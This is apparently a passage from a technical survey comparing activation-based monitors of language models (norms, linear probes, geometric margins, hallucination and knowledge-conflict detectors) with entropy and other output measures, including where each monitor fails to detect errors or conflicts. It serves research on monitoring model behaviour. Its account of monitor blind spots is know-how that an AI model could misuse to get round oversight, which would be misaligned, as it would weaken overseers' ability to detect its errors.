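They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, then measured language-modelling loss and subject-verb agreement. The loss is the average of $-\log q_t$ over the tokens of ordinary text, and it was 4.107 before any change. Agreement is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence, such as "The dogs run", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, "The dogs runs". It was 89.5% before any change.

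| Distance moved | Loss increase, length changed | Loss increase, angle changed | Agreement, length changed | Agreement, angle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as changing the length did. The ratio shrank at larger distances, as both kinds of change left the model close to useless. Agreement, however, fell more when the length changed. At a distance of 5, it fell 20.4 percentage points after a change of length and only 1.6 after rotation, even though the rotation almost doubled the loss.

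Vardhan and Teja link the agreement result to sentence structure. Words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree had slightly longer activations, and changing the lengths removed most of that pattern. But the original correlation between depth and length was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation and probably cannot explain the whole agreement result. The result still shows that a property can matter to a model's computation even when a probe can read very little from it.

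The 42.9 figure is an unreliable guide to other models for two reasons. First, the rotations were in random directions, which in a space this large are nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, so the test measured a general disturbance rather than a change from one meaning to another. Second, and more seriously, the loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect RMSNorm is responsible, since TinyLlama uses it and Pythia uses an older form of normalisation. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also use RMSNorm, but one reversed result is not enough to establish the cause. The probe results are a better guide to these models because Aparin and Gaintseva tested those models directly.

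### The norm as a signal of effort

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm is a useful signal in its own right. They used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of reasoning. These small networks learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They had models answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, and at each layer picked out the features that were more active during the reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, these features and the norm both stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers.

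Across the layers of four models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of the reasoning features. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the layers rank in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means that the orders are opposite.) Zhang and colleagues also computed three entropies at each layer, from the activation's entries, the attention weights, and the token predictions the output layer would make at that point. The entropies' correlations with the features' activity ranged from −0.72 to 0.02.

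The norm's advantage is smaller than the signs of these correlations suggest. A correlation of −0.72 is nearly as informative as one of 0.72, since a monitor can flip the sign. The correlation for the entropy of the token predictions was between −0.62 and −0.72 in all four models. The norm also tends to grow with depth whatever the model is doing, so any quantity that rises in late layers will correlate with it. Comparing activations within one layer avoids this problem. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, activations were consistently longer when the model reasoned in writing than when it answered directly.

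This need not contradict the probe results. Zhang and colleagues model the average activation during reasoning as a shared part plus a nearly perpendicular reasoning part. They measured lengths of about 186 and 117 for these, with a cosine of 0.057 between them, which gives a total length of

$$\sqrt{186^2 + 117^2 + 2 \times 0.057 \times 186 \times 117} \approx 225$$

Reasoning therefore makes the average activation about 21% longer than the shared part alone. If a perpendicular part of the same size instead encoded whether a claim was true, pointing one way for true and the opposite way for false, the total length would be about 220 in both cases. You could tell from the norm that a large component was present, but not which way it pointed.

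Truth and sentiment fit this account because each has two opposite sides. Toxicity fits less well because it is either present or absent, yet norm-only probes scored only 47% to 57% on it. Perhaps the toxicity component is too short relative to the rest of the activation to change the activation's length much.

To test whether long activations matter for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues shrank some activations to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the longest 1% at each layer cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 58.8% to 11.4%. Shrinking a random 1% cut it only to 46.8%. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the two results were nearly the same, at 47.6% and 48.6%. The comparison doesn't match the distances that the activations are moved. Shrinking a long vector to a tenth of its length moves it farther than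 shrinking a short one by the same factor, so some of the extra damage may come from the size of the change alone.

### What a norm monitor can be expected to catch

Effort is the best-supported account of what the norm measures, but more effort does not always make an answer more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest norm-based score. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, or two more problems out of 30, but fell from 28.8% to 26.8% on the short factual questions of NQ-Open. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation hurts when a model only needs to recall a fact, and state that the norm measures the intensity of deliberation, not factual correctness.

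The threshold is also hard to set. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that runs a layer again wherever the norm is unusually high. Qwen3-4B scored 70.0% on the same competition when the threshold was based on the norms in the current answer, but 23.3% when it was a fixed value taken from another benchmark. The norm also depends on the token's position. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far larger norm than the rest, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that pooling all prompt tokens raised the standard deviation to between 126% and 479% of the mean. A monitor that averaged the norm over a whole prompt would therefore partly measure the prompt's length.

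A norm monitor can detect instability that changes the norm. When Zhang and colleagues ran one layer of Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly, the norm grew rapidly, and they estimated that four repetitions would take it beyond the largest value the model normally produces. In Qwen3-4B, allowing up to eight repetitions reduced the competition score from the unmodified model's 60.0% to 36.7%. A limit on the norm could catch this kind of runaway process. But in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering test, perplexity rose more than 150-fold with the norm held at its original value, so a norm monitor at that layer would have shown no change.

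The evidence on unusual inputs is indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite work finding that image classifiers tend to produce longer activations for images like those in their training data than for unfamiliar ones. None of these three studies tested whether the norm can identify unusual prompts to a language model.

The probe results give little reason to expect a norm monitor to detect whether a claim is true, or whether a text is hostile or favourable. However, none of the three studies measured norms while a prompt contradicted a model's stored knowledge or while a model was lying, so they do not rule out that norms change during a conflict.

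*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* reports skewed activations in models about to follow a prompt that contradicts what they have learned. This skew doesn't show a change in length, because the three measures used (kurtosis, the Hoyer index and the Gini index) stay the same when every entry of the activation is doubled. They depend only on its direction. A linear probe in the same study detected the conflict in Llama3-8B with about 90% accuracy.

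## Conflicts built in the laboratory, where the right answer is known

To test how a monitor responds to a conflict, an experimenter has to know what the model has stored. With ordinary facts this is partly guesswork, so Liang and colleagues used 1,600 invented identifiers with five-digit codes.

### Contradicting a stored code

They trained the codes into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside a model's original, unchanged weights. They compared four placements. One adapter changed how attention selects tokens, another changed the content that attention carries over, a third changed the feed-forward networks, and a fourth changed all of these.

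When every training example used the same question template, all four adapters learned every code, but accuracy fell to zero when the question's word order changed. When the prompt supplied a different code, the model either copied that code or produced something that matched neither it nor the stored code.

After training on 53 templates, the feed-forward adapter recalled every code in any wording, but the model could no longer read a code from the prompt. When the prompt contradicted a stored code, the model got the first digit of the stored code right about 77% of the time, but by the fifth digit it was close to guessing. Entropy stayed flat from the first digit to the last, so a monitor that checks for rising entropy would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

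Entropy was flat but still differed slightly from that of correct recall. At the first digit, it averaged 0.111 bits on 50 conflict questions and 0.000 bits on ordinary recall. Ten equally likely digits would give 3.32 bits, so the model was very confident in both cases, but a very low threshold might still catch some conflicts. The decay may also be less complete than it sounds, because Liang and colleagues scored 32% of those 50 answers as correct. If "correct" means that the whole stored code matched, the fifth digit was right at least 32% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

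Their explanation is that each stored code forms an attractor basin, a region of activation space that draws in nearby activations. In a conflict, the basin and the prompt pull the activation in different directions. To test this, they compared activations during a conflict with those from normal recall and those from the original model following the prompt. With single-template training, the activations started nearer to recall and became nearer to prompt-following by the fourth and fifth digits, as the explanation predicts. With 53 templates, they stayed nearer to recall at every digit and in every layer, even though the later digits were often wrong. The comparison may favour recall because the prompt-following activations came from a model without the adapter, but being nearer to recall was clearly not enough to produce the stored code.

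### Confident answers about unknown identifiers

When asked about identifiers it had never seen, the original model declined to answer, but with any of the adapters it produced a code. With the adapter on the content that attention carries over, entropy was only 0.17 bits, yet the correct token ranked below 1,000th. Since there are only ten digits, nearly all the tokens ranked above it were not digits. This result shows that low entropy implies little about whether an answer is correct. The low rank is not a sign of lost knowledge, because the model had no way of knowing the right code.

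Attractor basins explain only some of these answers. The invented codes matched stored ones 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 16% of the matches belonged to the identifier whose stored activation was nearest. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the rest to a general bias towards codes the model had learned to output.

To detect such answers, they computed a geometric margin. For each stored identifier $i$ they averaged the final-layer activations over several wordings of the question, which gave a centre $m_i$. The margin of a new activation $h$, taken just before the first digit, is its distance to the nearest centre:

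$$\delta(h) = \min_i \|h - m_i\|$$

| Question | Number | Correct | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored identifier, familiar wording | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
| Stored identifier, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Stored identifier, contradicting prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
| Unknown identifier | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| Unknown identifier, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

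The margin separated right answers from wrong ones across all 450 questions with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. The AUROCs for separating stored identifiers in familiar wording from unknown ones were 1.000 and 0.981. The difference is larger in the comparison that Liang and colleagues emphasize. With the threshold set to catch all 100 unknown identifiers, entropy would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while the margin would reject none.

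Under this rule, the result for entropy depends on the single most confident wrong answer. About 13% of the answers about unknown identifiers had entropy near zero, so an operator willing to miss those could keep many more correct answers. The margin's advantage over entropy lies in this confident minority.

Neither signal detects conflict well. When the prompt contradicted a stored code, the nearest centre belonged to the right identifier in 96% of cases, and no measurement at the first digit reached an AUROC of 0.75. Liang and colleagues expected this, because the model has a stored answer and the activation can be close to it. They also trained a small network to estimate the margin and then the chance of a correct answer. It gave conflict questions an average confidence of 1.000, the same as for correct recall, although the model answered only 56% of those questions correctly. In the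 introduction, they promise to detect both failures with no false refusals, but their experiments achieve this only for unknown identifiers. The experiments show that an activation monitor detects ignorance better than entropy does, but they don't show the same for conflict.

The margin is also a single number. What distinguishes it from entropy and the norm is the information that goes into it, as expanding the squared distance shows:

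$$\|h - m_i\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\, h \cdot m_i + \|m_i\|^2$$

It combines the norm with dot products along 1,600 directions, one for each stored identifier, which makes it more like a subspace monitor than a scalar one. Computing it takes about 3.3 million multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the number the model uses for one token, but obtaining the centres is harder.

### Knowing the answers in advance

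A centre exists only for a fact that the experimenter knows the model has stored. This is easy to arrange with invented codes. To test the margin on real knowledge, Liang and colleagues asked the original model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.622 and a linear probe had one of 0.809.

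However, they built the 149 centres from the same 149 questions, each averaged over three wordings, and the 47 wrong answers had no centres. Every correct answer was therefore close to a centre partly by construction. An operator who could build centres this way would already know which answers were right.

A fairer test takes centres from one kind of question and applies them to another. With centres from questions about capitals only, the margin's AUROC was 0.171 on languages and 0.528 on continents, while entropy scored 1.000 and 0.512. A small network trained to predict the margin on capitals transferred better, scoring 1.000 on languages and 0.620 on continents, so activations may contain some general signal of familiarity. On TruthfulQA, the margin scored 0.858 with centres from that dataset's own correct answers, but 0.476 with centres from capitals.

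The geometry also depends on how the model learned its facts. When the feed-forward adapter was trained on only one question template, the margin's AUROC was 0.948 with 25 stored codes and 0.434 with 1,600. Training on 53 templates raised the AUROC for 1,600 codes to 0.993. Rare facts appear in fewer wordings than common ones in a model's training text, so the margin may be least reliable for facts that the model has barely learned.

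With the same task and base model, the comparison between a linear probe and entropy changed from one adapter to another. In one experiment, the probe scored 0.964 and entropy scored 0.967. In another, with a newly trained adapter, the probe scored 0.982 and entropy scored 0.623.

### A law for confident errors

Liang and colleagues also claim that confident errors become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two highest logits. When it is large, nearly all the probability goes to one token and entropy is low. In their models, entropy fell below 0.1 once $\Delta$ passed a threshold $\Delta^*$ of about 5. Among wrong answers, $\Delta$ roughly followed an exponential distribution with mean $\bar{\Delta}$. The share of wrong answers with entropy below 0.1 is then

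$$C = P(\Delta > \Delta^*) \approx e^{-\Delta^*/\bar{\Delta}}$$

For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA's trivia questions, the mean difference was 3.01 and the threshold was 4.75, so the formula predicts a share of 21%. The observed share was about 20%. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, the formula predicts 0.2%, and the observed share was 0.3%. Across 21 combinations of model and question set, the formula explained 88% of the variation.

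This is good evidence about the shape of the logit distribution, but not about attractor basins, because both sides of the equation come from the same output logits and the derivation doesn't involve a stored centre.

The link to model size is less exact than the formula. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $\bar{\Delta}$ grew roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Across families, Mistral-7B's share of confident errors on TriviaQA was 20.2%, more than three times the 6.4% for the larger Falcon3-10B. The law was tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so applying it to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

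Liang and colleagues call confident errors undetectable and estimate that they make up about 18% of all answers at 14 billion parameters. That figure matches NQ-Open, where the model got 66% of the questions wrong and 27% of those errors were confident, but the same calculation gives about 7% for TriviaQA. The word "undetectable" applies only to monitors of the output. On confident answers alone, entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while a linear probe trained on less confident answers reached 0.75.

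### Basins that depend on the task

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, use the same mathematical picture but interpret it in the opposite way. Liang and colleagues take an activation inside a basin to mean that the model has retrieved a stored fact, whereas Cherukuri and Varshney take it to mean that the model has fallen into a default state. They define this state as the average activation for uninformative prompts such as "Hello".

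They prove that an activation can become trapped near the default state. Suppose that each layer multiplies the activation's distance from that state by at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below 1. An activation within a distance $r$ of the state is then within $\alpha^n r$ of it after $n$ more layers. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, ten layers leave at most 11% of the original distance, and little of what was specific to the prompt survives. The proof assumes that layers shrink the distance this way, and only experiments can show whether real layers do.

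Their detector compares an activation's distance from the average of known hallucinations with its distance from the average of factual examples, and does not use the default state directly. The points equally far from both averages form a flat boundary perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, so the detector is close to an ordinary directional monitor.

Its performance depended heavily on the task. In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, but between 0.51 and 0.68 on summaries. Cherukuri and Varshney attribute this to the number of valid answers. The groups should be well separated when a question has one right answer, but less so for summaries, because a text has many acceptable ones. They also expect common misconceptions to be hard, because a model can recall a popular falsehood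 just as it recalls a fact.

Task dependence is well supported, but the results for their two larger models do not fit this explanation of it. On TruthfulQA, which consists of such misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.944 and Mistral-7B 0.939. On the short factual questions of HaluEval, they scored only 0.571 and 0.704.

The perfect scores on MuSiQue also call for caution. In Llama-3.2-1B, the detector scored 1.000 using activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing of the question. The prompts contained answers supplied by the dataset, so the detector may have learned a difference in wording between the right and wrong answers.

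### A direction for conflict itself

The 2024 study of the residual stream under knowledge conflicts provided early evidence that some models compute a feature for disagreement. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, looked for more specific features in three models that read both images and text. Each input contained a single conflict between the image and stored knowledge, the image and the text, or stored knowledge and the text. The models wrote more than 7,500 chains of reasoning, and an automated annotator marked the passages where a conflict appeared.

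A linear probe could detect a conflict and identify its type. When Tang and colleagues scored each passage by its highest-scoring token, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99. A larger non-linear classifier did about as well, which suggests that the models represent these conflicts along directions a linear probe can read. The linear probe was much less accurate on single tokens. In one test it missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens belonged to a conflict, only about one flag in five would be correct.

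The labels came from what the models wrote, so the probe learned to recognise conflicts that were already visible in the text. If a model follows one source and never mentions the other, the annotator has nothing to mark. An activation monitor would be most useful in such cases.

Tang and colleagues also counted the attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) at each layer whose output vector was longer than a fixed threshold. In the two models with 7 billion parameters, fewer heads passed the threshold on conflict tokens than on other tokens, most clearly in layers 18 to 22. In Llama-3.2V, more heads passed it, in layers 30 to 39. Because the effect reversed between architectures, a conflict threshold chosen on the 7-billion-parameter models would fail on Llama-3.2V. Attention adds these output vectors to the residual stream, but a norm monitor would measure the length of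 the stream itself, which could change differently or not at all.

### Knowing the custom and following the prompt

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts that models usually don't mention. They wrote 9,261 scenarios about social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. By custom, the host should put it aside and open it later. The prompt can name only the country, or it can add a false statement that people there open gifts immediately.

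When the prompt named only the country, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B gave advice that fitted the documented custom in 58%, 63% and 75% of cases. Adding the false statement reduced these rates to 18%, 16% and 43%. Most of the answers that did not fit the custom followed the false statement without reservation.

The models could still produce the right answer after reading the false statement. Of the scenarios Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, it answered only 25.5% correctly after reading the statement. When Arif and colleagues blocked the tokens after the user's message from attending to the statement, the figure rose to 88.9%. In Gemma it rose from 17.6% to 85.7%. These results do not show that the right and false answers were present in the same activation, because the intervention prevented later tokens from attending to the false one.

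Arif and colleagues looked directly for a conflict signal, a direction that separates false statements about customs from true ones only when the prompt names the country. Without a country, the statement contradicts nothing. All three models had such a direction, but it predicted whether the model would resist the false statement better in some models than in others. Its AUROC was 0.575 in Llama and Gemma, barely above chance, and 0.731 in Qwen, which also resisted most often. A probe trained directly on resistance did better, at 0.79 to 0.92, though a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.65 to 0.68.

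A conflict direction could still help a monitor when the model itself makes little use of it. In the original models, however, the direction separated false customs from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.69 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. After training on examples in which the target answer corrected a false custom, these figures rose to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.98. The trained models resisted false customs 85% to 92% of the time, but they also followed true statements 5 to 7 percentage points less often. How well a monitor can detect a conflict therefore depends on training, and a direction that works in one version of a model may be too weak in another.

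### Conflicts hidden by addition

The signal could be weak because the residual stream adds contributions together. If attention adds +3 along the direction of an answer and the feed-forward network adds −3, the total is 0, as if neither had contributed. Later layers receive only the total, but a monitor can record the two contributions before they are added. Attention brings in context, and Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) associate feed-forward networks with memory. In *DUD*, they argue that detectors that merge the two contributions discard evidence of conflict between context and memory.

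Their method measures the two separately. It runs the model once normally and once with random noise added to the input, which lowers the probability of the original answer. It then repeats the noisy run with one module's output in one layer restored to its normal value. The restoration score is

$$S = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. A model with 32 layers gives 64 scores, and a small neural network learns to predict errors from them. Most scores are negative, because one normal output in an otherwise noisy run tends to make matters worse. Wrong answers generally have the more negative scores.

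In all 12 combinations of model and question set, this detector's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.18 higher than that of a probe that merges the contributions. Using the scores from only attention or only the feed-forward networks in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The two sets of scores therefore carry different information about errors. It is less clear whether that information is about conflict, because Bu and colleagues labelled answers only as right or wrong, by their overlap with a reference answer, and did not use prompts that contradicted a known memory for this comparison. The method needs a separate run for every score, so it takes far more compute than a linear probe.

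### When disagreement does raise entropy

Not every internal disagreement leaves the output confident. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained one probe on judgements based on moral rules (deontology) and another on judgements based on consequences (utilitarianism). Given the probes' probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$ for the same scenario, they computed

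$$\text{conflict} = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

The score is high only if the probes disagree and both are confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, while 0.9 and 0.5 give 0, because a probability of 0.5 means the second probe has zero confidence. The score depends on two directions together, like the product of coordinates in the four-state example.

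Xu and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each scenario and measured the entropy of the choices. Scenarios with more conflict had higher entropy in all three models they tested, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. In this experiment, a scalar computed from the outputs responded to conflict, as it should when both sides still influence the answer. But the correlations account for only 8% to 13% of the variation, and the method probably inflates them, because it compared only scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict score.

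Further checks by Xu and colleagues cast doubt on what the probes measure. Rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed the probes' predictions. Steering the model along the probe directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. Harder scenarios may make both the probes and the model less consistent, and the team has not yet controlled for difficulty.

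## Hallucination detectors compared on the same questions

In the experiments with invented codes, entropy could stay flat while a model contradicted a code it had stored. Ordinary facts are harder to test this way because nobody has a list of what a model has learned. Two studies from 2025 therefore first check whether a model can answer a question, then look for confident errors on it.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

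*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) use the same three-step test. The first step is to ask a model the same question several times (six in *HACK*) and keep the question only if every answer is right. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right every time on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about one third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 3% to 5% of questions.

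They then ask the question again with new text before it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the new text is either a child's request for help with a school project or a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds more ordinary prompts, some of which just ask for accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. The new prompts caused errors on 4% to 14% of the questions that the models had always answered correctly.

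The last step is to measure how certain the model was of each wrong answer. Both studies use the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. They set each threshold where it best separates right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. In *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

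These shares cover only errors on questions that the model can answer. With ordinary prompts, Mistral-7B got about 9% of the known questions from Natural Questions wrong, and about 40% of such errors were certain by first-token probability, or roughly 36 certain errors per 1,000 known questions. Semantic entropy classed only 20% of the errors as certain, but it had no such advantage in the instruction-tuned version, where it classed 31% as certain, compared with 29% for token probability.

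In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested their claim about knowledge by steering activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This should help only if the model has the right answer to retrieve. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on questions the models had always got wrong. The difference supports the division into two groups, but steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected, so it cannot confirm that the model knew any particular answer.

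The certain errors tended to recur when the prompt changed, so they were not random. In Mistral-7B, 41% of the certain errors made under either of two kinds of ordinary prompt were made under both, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, whereas about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

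*HACK* also compares ways of withholding wrong answers. Methods based on certainty did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on those the model was certain about, while linear probes on the 15th layer performed almost as well on these as on the rest. Some of that difference was unavoidable because these errors were selected for scoring high on one measure of certainty, so other measures of certainty were likely to miss them too. The comparison confirms that models make errors they are certain about and that probes can catch some of them, but it cannot show how much better a probe would be on ordinary queries.

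### Misconceptions and standard questions

The comparison by Cho and colleagues is fairer to scalar monitors because they did not select questions by the model's certainty. They gave 11 models right and wrong answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and trained a linear probe on each model's activation at the answer's last token. They put all the answers to a question in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not score well by memorizing questions. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 in GPT-2, the smallest model, to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

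In the four models where output measures were also tested, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. Entropy scored 0.51 or 0.52, semantic entropy between 0.55 and 0.60, and P(True) between 0.44 and 0.64. The norm had an AUROC of 0.508 in GPT-2, 0.608 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.621 in Mistral-7B, while the best detectors trained on labels reached 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89 in the same models. The norm was therefore slightly informative in the two newer models, but far too weak to be a useful monitor.

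TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for confidence-based detectors because a model trained on human text may have learned the misconceptions its questions target. Such a model gives the false answer a high probability, and its confidence mostly reflects how strongly it learned the claim. Semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so the model's samples nearly always agreed in both cases.

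Cho and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2-7B with three standard question sets. They compared P(True) with a detector that measures how far an activation is from the average activation for right answers and from the average for wrong answers.

| Questions | P(True) | Distance from the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
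| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On the standard questions the difference was at most 0.03, and P(True) was slightly ahead on CommonsenseQA, so Cho and colleagues do not claim that activations are better in general. The result for misconceptions is also inexact, because P(True) scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA with the same model in their main comparison, though both P(True) scores are far below 0.93.

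P(True) is the fairest output measure in tests like this because it scores the particular answer the benchmark supplies. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) points out that methods that sample new answers instead measure the model's uncertainty about the question. Suppose every question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and a monitor's score depends only on the question. The right and wrong answers then have the same set of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5 however informative the monitor might be in real use.

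Aiersilan's results fit this explanation. Across three models and four question sets, the sampling methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54, while linear probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00. The low scores result from the test, so they should not count against sampling.

### How many directions, and what shape of boundary

Cho and colleagues trained linear probes on one to 32 directions, and every model did best with between two and eight. GPT-2 scored 0.76 with three directions but 0.62 with 32, while the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored only about 0.01 below its best result with 32.

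The extra directions hurt because they all come from the same limited set of labelled answers, so the later ones increasingly fit chance patterns in the training set. In GPT-2, the standard deviation between test runs grew accordingly, from 0.003 with one direction to 0.034 with 32.

Despite this decline, the rest of the activation may still matter. Cho and colleagues' ordinary probes, which read every entry and used a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, scored higher than the best small subspace in nine of the 11 models. In GPT-2, the ordinary probe scored 0.80 and the subspace scored 0.76. A few directions therefore carry most of the signal that this method can find, but the whole signal may not fit into them.

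Using the best number of directions instead of one raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.07. The subspace probe's final rule was a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it was equivalent to a single direction, and the extra coordinates only helped to choose a better one. The distance-based detector performed about as well as the linear probes in the same subspace. It did slightly worse when right and wrong answers were each represented by two or three averages instead of one, so right answers seem to form one cluster and wrong answers another.

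Finding the two averages takes few labels. With 25 labelled answers, the distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.69 in GPT-2 and 0.78 in Qwen2-7B. With 400, it reached 0.91 in Qwen2-7B.

The direction also affects the model's answers. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations one way along it, the model got 61% of held-out TruthfulQA questions wrong, compared with 52% when they pushed the other way. Pushing along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment on five models, they swapped coordinates between right and wrong answers to see whether the predicted label would switch too. This worked best with one to five coordinates.

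Aiersilan tested whether a curved boundary would do better than a straight one. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers, had an AUROC within 0.01 of the linear probe's in all 12 combinations of model and question set. If truth had depended on the product of two coordinates, as in the four-state example, the linear probe would have performed at chance and the network could have been nearly perfect.

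There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this result. Each question set kept 80 of its 400 items for testing. With so few items, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test could have missed a small advantage for either probe. More importantly, the four-state example needs a model that sometimes affirms a statement and sometimes denies it. The benchmark answers mostly assert something, so they rarely produce the case in which a single direction must fail. Cho and colleagues also list negation as a case they did not study.

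### One cosine against a learned direction

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors on Llama-3.3-70B using six question sets, then tested a few of them on 11 more models. Two of the 22 are useful to compare because they start from the same activations but discard different amounts of information.

HalluShift, in the version that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, measures how far the activation turns between two layers:

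$$s = 1 - \cos\left(h^{(48)}, h^{(68)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(48)}$ and $h^{(68)}$ are the activations at layers 48 and 68 of the model's 80 layers, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A large angle between them is supposed to indicate a hallucination. The score depends on this angle but not on where either vector points, so it is a scalar monitor in the same sense as the norm.

DRIFT keeps the directions of change. It takes the activations at four layers and subtracts them in pairs, which gives six difference vectors with 8,192 entries each. It adds the cosine between the two layers and the length of the difference for each pair, for a total of

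$$6 \times (8{,}192 + 2) = 49{,}164$$

numbers. A linear probe then learns from labelled examples how to weight them. HalluShift's cosine is among these inputs, so DRIFT can use everything HalluShift uses.

| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Average over the answer's tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | One extra run of the model | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
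| HalluShift | One cosine | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | Linear probe on one layer | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.911 |
| DRIFT | Linear probe on changes between layers | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.915 |

On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, DRIFT scored 0.915 and HalluShift 0.31. Reversing HalluShift's ranking would raise its score to 0.69, so the information lost by reducing the change to one cosine accounts for about 0.22 of the gap. The rest came from a wrong assumption about the cosine's sign. Reversal would help much less on TruthfulQA, where it would give 0.57, and would not help on RAGTruth.

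DRIFT also trains on labels and HalluShift does not, so comparing them mixes two differences. SAPLMA, a linear probe from 2023, reads one layer and ignores changes between layers, yet it scored 0.911. A version of DRIFT that joined the activations of several layers without subtracting them also scored 0.911. The advantage came from learning a direction with labels, and the changes between layers added almost nothing.

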